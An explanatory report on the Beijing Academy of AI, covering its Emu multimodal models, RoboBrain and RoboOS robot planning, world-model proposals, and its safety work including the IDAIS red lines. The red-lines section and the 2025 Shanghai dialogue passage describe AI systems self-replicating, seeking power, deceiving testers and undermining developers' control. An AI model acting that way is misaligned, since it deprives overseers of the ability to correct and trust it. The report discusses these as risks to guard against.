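*Nature* published a paper on Emu3 in January 2026. In Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang says the work dates from 2024 and used the first version of Emu3, although some Chinese reports link the paper to its successor. The scores above come from the 2024 technical report. Huang mentions one robotics test in the *Nature* paper. The team turned Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, and tested it on CALVIN, a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out chains of instructions.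 He says it did as well as models designed for robots, but gives no figures.

Huang argues that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future, so next-token prediction should work for any kind of data. He grants that diffusion makes realistic pictures but thinks it neglects the relationships between the things in them. However, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, points out that errors build up in long outputs because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Generating one token at a time is also slow. Without special software, Emu3 took 260 seconds to make one image.

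### Emu3.5 brings diffusion back

BAAI's *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model about four times as large, with 34.1 billion parameters. Most of its 13 trillion training tokens came from 63 million internet videos, about 790 years of footage. The researchers took a still frame roughly every four seconds and placed the frames in order among the transcribed speech. The model can learn from this what a scene looks like a few seconds later and what people said about it. A better tokenizer reduced the number of tokens needed for a 512-by-512 image from 4,096 to 1,024.

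To make Emu3.5 generate images faster, the team adapted it after the main training. The adapted model starts with noise in place of all of an image's tokens and corrects them together over several rounds, rather than generating them one at a time. This method, a kind of diffusion that the team calls Discrete Diffusion Adaptation, cut the time for a large image from 512 seconds to 22, with almost no loss on quality tests. A separate diffusion model fills in the motion between still frames to make video, and another can sharpen the images. In 2026 BAAI still described Emu3.5 as purely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts one token after another. That is true of the main training but not of how the finished model produces images.

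Emu3.5 is a strong image generator. It scored 4.41 out of 5 on ImgEdit, an image-editing test that GPT-4.1 marks, compared with 4.28 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It also did better than most rivals at putting legible text into images, though Alibaba's Qwen-Image was better with long Chinese passages.

There is less evidence that Emu3.5 is a world model. In one test, it and the Google model each produced a series of pictures and captions showing a robot doing a task, such as folding a shirt. ChatGPT rated Emu3.5's version better in 67.1% of cases and Google's in 30.5%. It was judging whether the pictures looked consistent and physically plausible, and no robot carried out the tasks. Only 10 of the 331 starting scenes were new photographs of real rooms, and BAAI had trained Emu3.5 on 973,000 examples in the same format. The team calls the model's storytelling and step-by-step guidance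 "under-evaluated". The model can also take account of at most 16 frames of 720 by 720 pixels, because each frame takes about 2,000 tokens and the model can work with only 32,768.

### RoboBrain and RoboOS

For robots, BAAI splits the work between a "brain" that plans and a "cerebellum" that moves. The brain is RoboBrain, a multimodal model that runs in the cloud. The cerebellum is a library of skills on each robot, such as grasping, navigation and small vision-language-action models. RoboOS is the software that connects them. Tan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RoboOS*, describe what happens when someone gives an order:

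1. RoboBrain looks up the places and objects involved in a memory that all the robots share. It also checks which robots are free and what each can do.
2. It breaks the order into subtasks and draws up a graph showing which have to wait for others.
3. A scheduler hands out the subtasks. Those that don't depend on each other run at the same time on different robots, and some need two robots together.
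4. For each subtask, a software agent picks skills from the robot's library and reacts to failure. If a robot looking for an egg finds none in the kitchen, the agent can send it to the fridge.
5. The robots update the shared memory as they go, so that the next plan starts from where things are now.

At most, RoboBrain marks where on an object to take hold and sketches a path for the hand. The robot's own controller runs the motors, which makes it easier to use the same model with many different robot bodies.

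The team built this version of RoboBrain on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rather than on Emu3. They trained it further on robot data, including 45,000 planning problems that they had DeepSeek-V3 write. On a test of planning for several robots, RoboBrain then scored 81.7%, against 53.6% for the original Qwen model and 76.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Overtaking a model with 685 billion parameters is impressive for one so small, though the test used the same three settings as the training problems (restaurants, homes and supermarkets). DeepSeek-V3 also came within six points with no special training.

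Tan and colleagues also demonstrated RoboOS on real robots. A humanoid and a two-armed robot made and delivered a burger, another pair fetched an orange and a knife, and robots in a third demonstration chose and packed a gift. The main text reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the system can work but not how often. The team did not test it in factories or warehouses.

RoboBrain 2.0 followed in June 2025, in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's president, called it the world's most powerful open-source model for robots, and The Express Tribune reported that it was 17% faster and 74% more accurate than the version of three months earlier. The *RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report* (2025) covers nine tests of spatial reasoning. On one of them, about depth and position, the larger model scored 83.6, slightly below the smaller one, so size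 was evidently not the main limit there. Version 2.5, presented in *RoboBrain 2.5* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reasons about positions in three dimensions and estimates how far a task has progressed. *RoboOS-NeXT* (2025) extends the shared memory so that a team of robots can keep going when one of them fails. Its real-world demonstrations again took place in a restaurant, a home and a supermarket.

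### Predicting the next physical state

In 2026 BAAI proposed that AI should move from predicting the next token to predicting the next physical state, which means predicting how an action will change the current state of things. Wang illustrates the need for this with a cup of coffee and a capped bottle of water. If both fall off a table, the coffee ruins the carpet, while the bottle probably does little harm. People carry the two differently because they foresee this, but he told 贝壳财经 that robots can't yet do so.

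BAAI sorts existing world models into four classes and finds fault with each.

| Centred on | Examples | BAAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Vision-language and vision-language-action models | They learn the world as text describes it, without the physical consequences |
| Pixels | Sora, Seedance | They learn what the world looks like |
| 3D structure | World Labs' Marble | The shape of a space does not give its physical state |
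| Visual representations | LeCun's JEPA models | A change in compressed visual features is not a physical law |

In *世界模型是下一代人工智能的基座模型* (2026), an interview with the China Securities Journal, Wang points out that a video generator will show a pig flying because its training didn't require it to follow real physics. His objection also applies to Emu3.5, which learned from internet videos and predicts what the next frame looks like. BAAI calls Emu3 and Emu3.5 the world's first native multimodal world models, but by BAAI's own classification they seem to belong mostly with the pixel models.

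BAAI's proposed fifth way is Physis-v0.1, which it announced in June 2026. An encoder compresses video, depth readings, 3D scans and touch into one list of numbers, called the latent state. The model predicts how that state will change, and decoders turn the predicted state into whatever output an application needs. BAAI says the model handles more than 50 complex physical scenarios.

This is less of a departure than "fifth way" suggests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, has a standard formula for models of this type:

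$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state and $a_t$ is the action. LeCun's models also predict in a latent space, so Physis differs mainly in what goes into the state. BAAI's four classes leave out models that track physical quantities directly, such as position, speed, mass and friction. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a robotics tutorial, treats such models as an established class. These models already predict the next physical state, though someone has to choose the quantities and match a simulator to the scene.

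BAAI billed Physis as the world's first general world foundation model, but the launch reports give no test scores to support this. Wang told 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) that the model was "very preliminary" and still in training, and that BAAI had not made any major world-model release. The claim to be first is also hard to check because researchers have no agreed definition of a world model, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes. Wang wants a common benchmark for next-state prediction. He says the field needs more real physical data because simulators are never fully accurate, and he expects development to take at least three to five more years. BAAI is also working on RoboBrain Orca, a robot brain that would predict physical states.

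The Wujie family also includes biology models, a goal that dates to BAAI's 2021 plans for physics and life-science models. Brainμ turns brain recordings from people, macaques and mice into tokens, and OpenComplex2.5 models flexible proteins for drug discovery.

### Does a robot need its own model?

General models may overtake this work before it is finished. In a November 2026 interview, 贝壳财经 told Wang that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might replace specialised robot models. Wang agreed that Astra was a major advance and said language models would do a great deal in coding, mathematics and science, but for physical work he expected a system of several models, some general and some specialised.

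He gave three reasons. A huge model is expensive to run. A model in the cloud depends on the network, and a factory can't accept a production line that stops whenever the connection falters. Physical mistakes may also be impossible to undo, so a robot bringing water to an old person has to know whether the water is scalding and whether it will spill.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't all favour specialised models. Wang himself expects the cost of running models to keep falling. The network problem affects any model that runs in the cloud, including the brain in BAAI's RoboOS. Skills stored on the robot might let it finish a movement during an outage, but it couldn't make a new plan. Until someone has tested both RoboBrain and Astra, physical harm is as much a concern with one as with the other, and BAAI is preparing safety tests for robots. DeepSeek-V3's planning score suggests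 that general models could take over the brain's job fairly soon. The fast controllers on the robot would be harder to replace because they need data about force and touch, and the internet has very little of it.

### Setting the agenda or following it

The guests at BAAI's annual conference have changed along with its research. In 2023 the stars were Sam Altman of OpenAI and the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024 they were the founders of Chinese language-model companies, and so many people crowded around Moonshot's Yang Zhilin that staff had to help him leave. In 2025 Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree needed an escort, and robots fought and danced on the main stage. The 2026 conference, about world models and AI that improves itself, drew more than 10,000 registrations but had no comparable star.

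The guest list at BAAI's conference suggests that BAAI follows the industry. ChatGPT was already famous when Altman spoke, and Wang told 每日经济新闻 that each change of headliner reflected a shift in the industry's attention. He described the conference as "more like a platform". But BAAI had more influence on the 2024 line-up than the guest list implies, since Yang and other founders had worked on Wudao years before they became well known.

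BAAI's research went against the trend in video generation, but not in world models. With Emu3, it used next-token prediction for video when nearly all its competitors used diffusion. But OpenAI was already presenting Sora as a simulator of the physical world in 2024, and according to Wang, the term "world model" had been fashionable, and widely misused, for half a year before BAAI made it the theme of its 2026 conference. He also thinks AI coding may affect industry faster and more directly than world models over the next two or three years.

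## Safety principles and international dialogue, 2019 to 2026

BAAI began working on AI safety before it had any large models. On 25 May 2019, six months after opening, it released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a list of 15 rules for the research, use and governance of AI. Zeng Yi, who ran BAAI's ethics and safety centre, led the drafting. BAAI's research has changed direction several times since then, but its safety work has changed much less and still consists largely of statements and meetings.

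### The Beijing AI Principles

Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences endorsed the Principles on the day they were released. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) also lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. But according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), these companies took part through an industry league, which commits each of them to less than a direct endorsement would.

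| Area | What the Principles ask for |
|---|---|
| Research (7 principles) | Serve humanity and nature, respect privacy and freedom, control risks, make systems fairer and easier to audit, share AI through open platforms |
| Use (3) | Understand a system well enough to avoid misusing it, obtain informed consent, train the people it affects |
| Governance (5) | Take care over jobs, avoid a "malicious AI race", revise the rules as AI develops, write more detailed guidelines, study the risks of superintelligence |

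Most of these requests are too vague to enforce. Developers should give "sufficient" thought to ethical risks and make systems "as fair as possible", but the text doesn't specify who decides what is sufficient, and it includes no complaints procedure or penalties. Two years later, BAAI promoted Wudao 2.0 on its size despite the warning about a race. Because the text doesn't define a malicious race, BAAI could say that it was not in one.

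TechNode still thought the Principles had more substance than those published the same week by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, partly because the Beijing text acknowledged the risks of superintelligence. It mainly objected that the Principles were hard to take seriously while the Chinese government was using AI for mass surveillance, including of particular ethnic groups. This criticizes the state more than BAAI, but TechNode thought the science ministry, one of BAAI's backers, had very likely approved the text. The principles on use also never mention the state as a user.

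The Principles also recommend both open platforms and control of risks, but don't mention that the two might conflict. A developer can't recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. This hardly mattered to BAAI in 2019, but it does now because open models are a large part of its work.

Zeng wanted the document to start a conversation abroad. China Services Info's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* quotes him on "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". BAAI published the document in English, while Chinese companies had mostly discussed their principles in Chinese.

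### Altman and Hinton at the 2023 conference

The dialogue Zeng wanted was most visible at BAAI's conference in June 2023, the same month BAAI released its Aquila language models. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* describes a particular focus on risk and ethics, with Geoffrey Hinton and the AI safety advocates Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark among the speakers. Researchers from Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta attended in person or online. A deputy mayor of Beijing and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, spoke at the opening. Wu represented China at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November.

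Sam Altman opened the safety session by video. According to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023), he argued that alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people intend, is so hard that it needs the best researchers from around the world, including China. He also said that OpenAI would open-source more of its models as part of its safety efforts, but did not say which ones or when. Altman was on a world tour to promote AI governance, though a few weeks earlier he had said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if a proposed law there made companies liable for how people use their systems.

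Russell was more critical of the industry. He told Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, that his biggest worry was the apparently unrestrained competition among technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). He also warned that machines may try to change how people behave. The programme in Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) lists Hinton as the closing speaker. Some scientists at the conference wanted countries to work together on a legal framework for AI, Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) reports.

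### The Beijing red lines

These speeches were not binding. A joint statement followed in October 2023, when Yao, Russell, the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, signed the statement.

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. BAAI was the local partner and did not start the series. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, says the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted the event "in collaboration with" BAAI. The scientists agreed on a statement and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic.

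Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, counted 24 signatories, while the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, shows 25. Three of them led BAAI: Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan. Zeng, Yao, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, also signed. Concordia AI was most struck by the signatures of Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, who had not expressed major concerns about such risks before.

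IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits:

1. Replication and improvement: an AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building another system that is at least about as capable also counts.
2. Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly" increase its own power and influence.
3. Weapons: no system should make it substantially easier to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
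4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other four lines.

The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. This is strict, but it lets developers test for violations before release. The limit on power seeking applies only to what a system does, and people could argue at length about what "unduly" means. The deception limit covers only deception about the other limits, but it is essential because a system that can fool its testers could pass all the other tests.

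To enforce the limits, the statement calls on governments to register models and training runs above a threshold of computation or capability, which it doesn't specify. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems won't cross the limits. Developers and government funders would also spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

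None of this was binding, and Concordia AI pointed out that Zhipu and ByteDance had not committed themselves to concrete measures. At a Chinese round table that month, Zhang Hongjiang supported spending at least 10% or 15% on safety, less than half the share he had just endorsed. He also said that AI could lead to human extinction and that every future model should have a safety certificate. Concordia AI thought these were probably his strongest public remarks on the subject.

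Later dialogues were more specific. In Venice in September 2024, Wang and Zhang Hongjiang signed a call for international agreements on AI emergencies. Under these agreements, national safety authorities would commit to having models registered, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Participants in a Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 concluded that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' attempts to control them, which is close to the red line on deception. The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, dealt with cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the dialogue's warning that people with little technical skill would have some state-level hacking abilities within a year. BAAI has co-hosted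 only the Beijing dialogue.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

BAAI also played a small part in creating China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the first sign of it to a panel at BAAI's June 2024 conference. Tegmark raised the subject, and several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have such an institute.

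The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including BAAI, Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it that June, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models, and it mainly represented China abroad.

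However, some of its members test models. Singer and colleagues say BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government telecoms academy have done substantial testing. Together, their tests range from whether a model damages China's image to whether it helps people make dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. BAAI has also worked with Singapore on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Zeng now directs a separate safety institute for the city of Beijing.

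### The Entity List

On 25 March 2025, about six weeks after the Paris event, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations the department considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), accuses BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring or trying to acquire American goods to support China's military modernisation. It says the two "have developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes".

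The bureau accused both organisations together, so it is unclear which of them it thinks did what. BAAI is known for models, so the chips may be the company's. The rule lists the two at B201D-1 and B201C-1, on the same floor of the same building, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one. The rule includes no evidence for the military charge. The legal standard is only "reasonable cause to believe", and a committee from several US departments can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

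Anyone sending BAAI an item that falls under US export rules now needs a licence, which the bureau will normally refuse. The restriction also covers some products made outside the United States, so BAAI can't avoid it simply by buying from another country.

BAAI called the decision groundless and asked Washington to reverse it. Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025) quotes its shock that the US had listed "a private, non-profit research organization". "Private" is an odd word for an institute that a city government and a national ministry helped set up, though it may just be the translation of a legal category. China's foreign ministry called the listing "typical hegemonism" and promised to take "necessary steps". Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025) reports that BAAI cited its public research, more than 600 million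 model downloads and its part in international safety dialogues in its defense. This shows that BAAI is open, but it doesn't answer the military charge, since an institute can publish most of its work and still do some for the armed forces.

The listing has not cut BAAI off from American scientists. Two American Turing Award winners spoke at its June 2026 conference (闫, 2026, *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference*). Whitfield Diffie, a founder of modern cryptography, discussed AI and security with a BAAI researcher, and Andrew Barto spoke by video about reinforcement learning. People could also still download BAAI's models, because the listing restricts what BAAI can receive. Joint technical work is probably harder, because testing a model together can involve software and know-how that need a licence, whereas a conference talk is mostly public information. Singer and colleagues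 expected the listing to become a further barrier between American institutions and CnAISDA's members.

### Shared limits or standing abroad?

Scientists who fear the same disasters may be slowly agreeing on limits despite their governments' rivalry. Alternatively, a state-backed institute may be gaining respectability abroad while giving up little, by signing non-binding statements. Slashdot's news summary *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* took the officials' presence in Beijing in 2024 as a sign of tacit official endorsement, which is consistent with both interpretations.

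Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophe, and that the government supports them mainly because it wants a place in global discussions. CnAISDA's name also suggests mixed motives, because "safety" comes before "development" in the English version and after it in the Chinese.

BAAI's interest in safety seems to have been partly sincere and partly about its reputation. Zhang Hongjiang spoke about human extinction to a Chinese audience, which he would hardly have needed to do if he only wanted to impress foreigners. But BAAI also cited the dialogues as evidence of its good conduct as soon as it was in trouble with Washington. The ideas may also be influencing Chinese policy. In April 2025 China's top leaders held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems to monitor risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues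 think the CnAISDA group may have had some influence on this.

### BAAI's own models

A better test of BAAI's sincerity is whether it accepts limits on its own work. The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers such as BAAI. To meet that standard, BAAI would have to publish safety results for its own models and say in advance what result would stop a release.

BAAI's record on setting safety thresholds is hard to establish. Singer and colleagues describe its evaluation work but mention no threshold at which it would withhold one of its own models. They discuss an international pledge to set such thresholds, dating from the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. The Chinese signatories they name, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, are all companies, as are the 17 signatories of a domestic version. BAAI trains and releases models much as these companies do, but it may face less pressure to sign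 because it is a non-profit.

Most of BAAI's models are probably far from the red lines. BGE only turns text into lists of numbers, and Emu3.5 mostly generates images. BAAI may affect the risk more through FlagOS, which makes other developers' models, including Alibaba's largest, easier to run. If a model like that turned out to be dangerous, FlagOS would have increased the number of machines able to run it. The Beijing statement calls for governments to be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models, which is very difficult once the weights are public.

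The people who signed that statement disagree about open models. Bengio has warned that releasing ever more powerful open models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying replied, in an article about CnAISDA's launch, that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Zhang Hongjiang likewise favours open models because outsiders can check them. His proposal to certify every model could satisfy both sides, but only if certification came before release, because people would already have copies of any model that failed afterwards.

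The limit on self-improvement is also becoming relevant to BAAI. "AI self-evolution" was among the most discussed subjects at its 2026 conference, where Barto said that reinforcement learning would be central to systems that improve themselves. The Beijing statement allows self-improvement that people approve and assist, so this doesn't breach it. Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest told the conference that AI will eventually build AI but that humans should remain the driving force, 每日经济新闻 reported. But when a model's weights are open, anyone who has downloaded it could give the required human approval.

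BAAI's newest safety projects are more practical. In June 2026 it presented an AI agent for biosecurity, the same month that Tsinghua reported the London dialogue's warning about biological misuse. Wang has also promised test data and standards for robot safety in December 2026, and that deadline had not passed as of 5 December. These could give developers definite requirements to pass or fail, which the 2019 Principles left to later guidelines. But BAAI also makes RoboBrain, so it would be writing the tests for its own model, and the standards will be more convincing if someone else judges the results.
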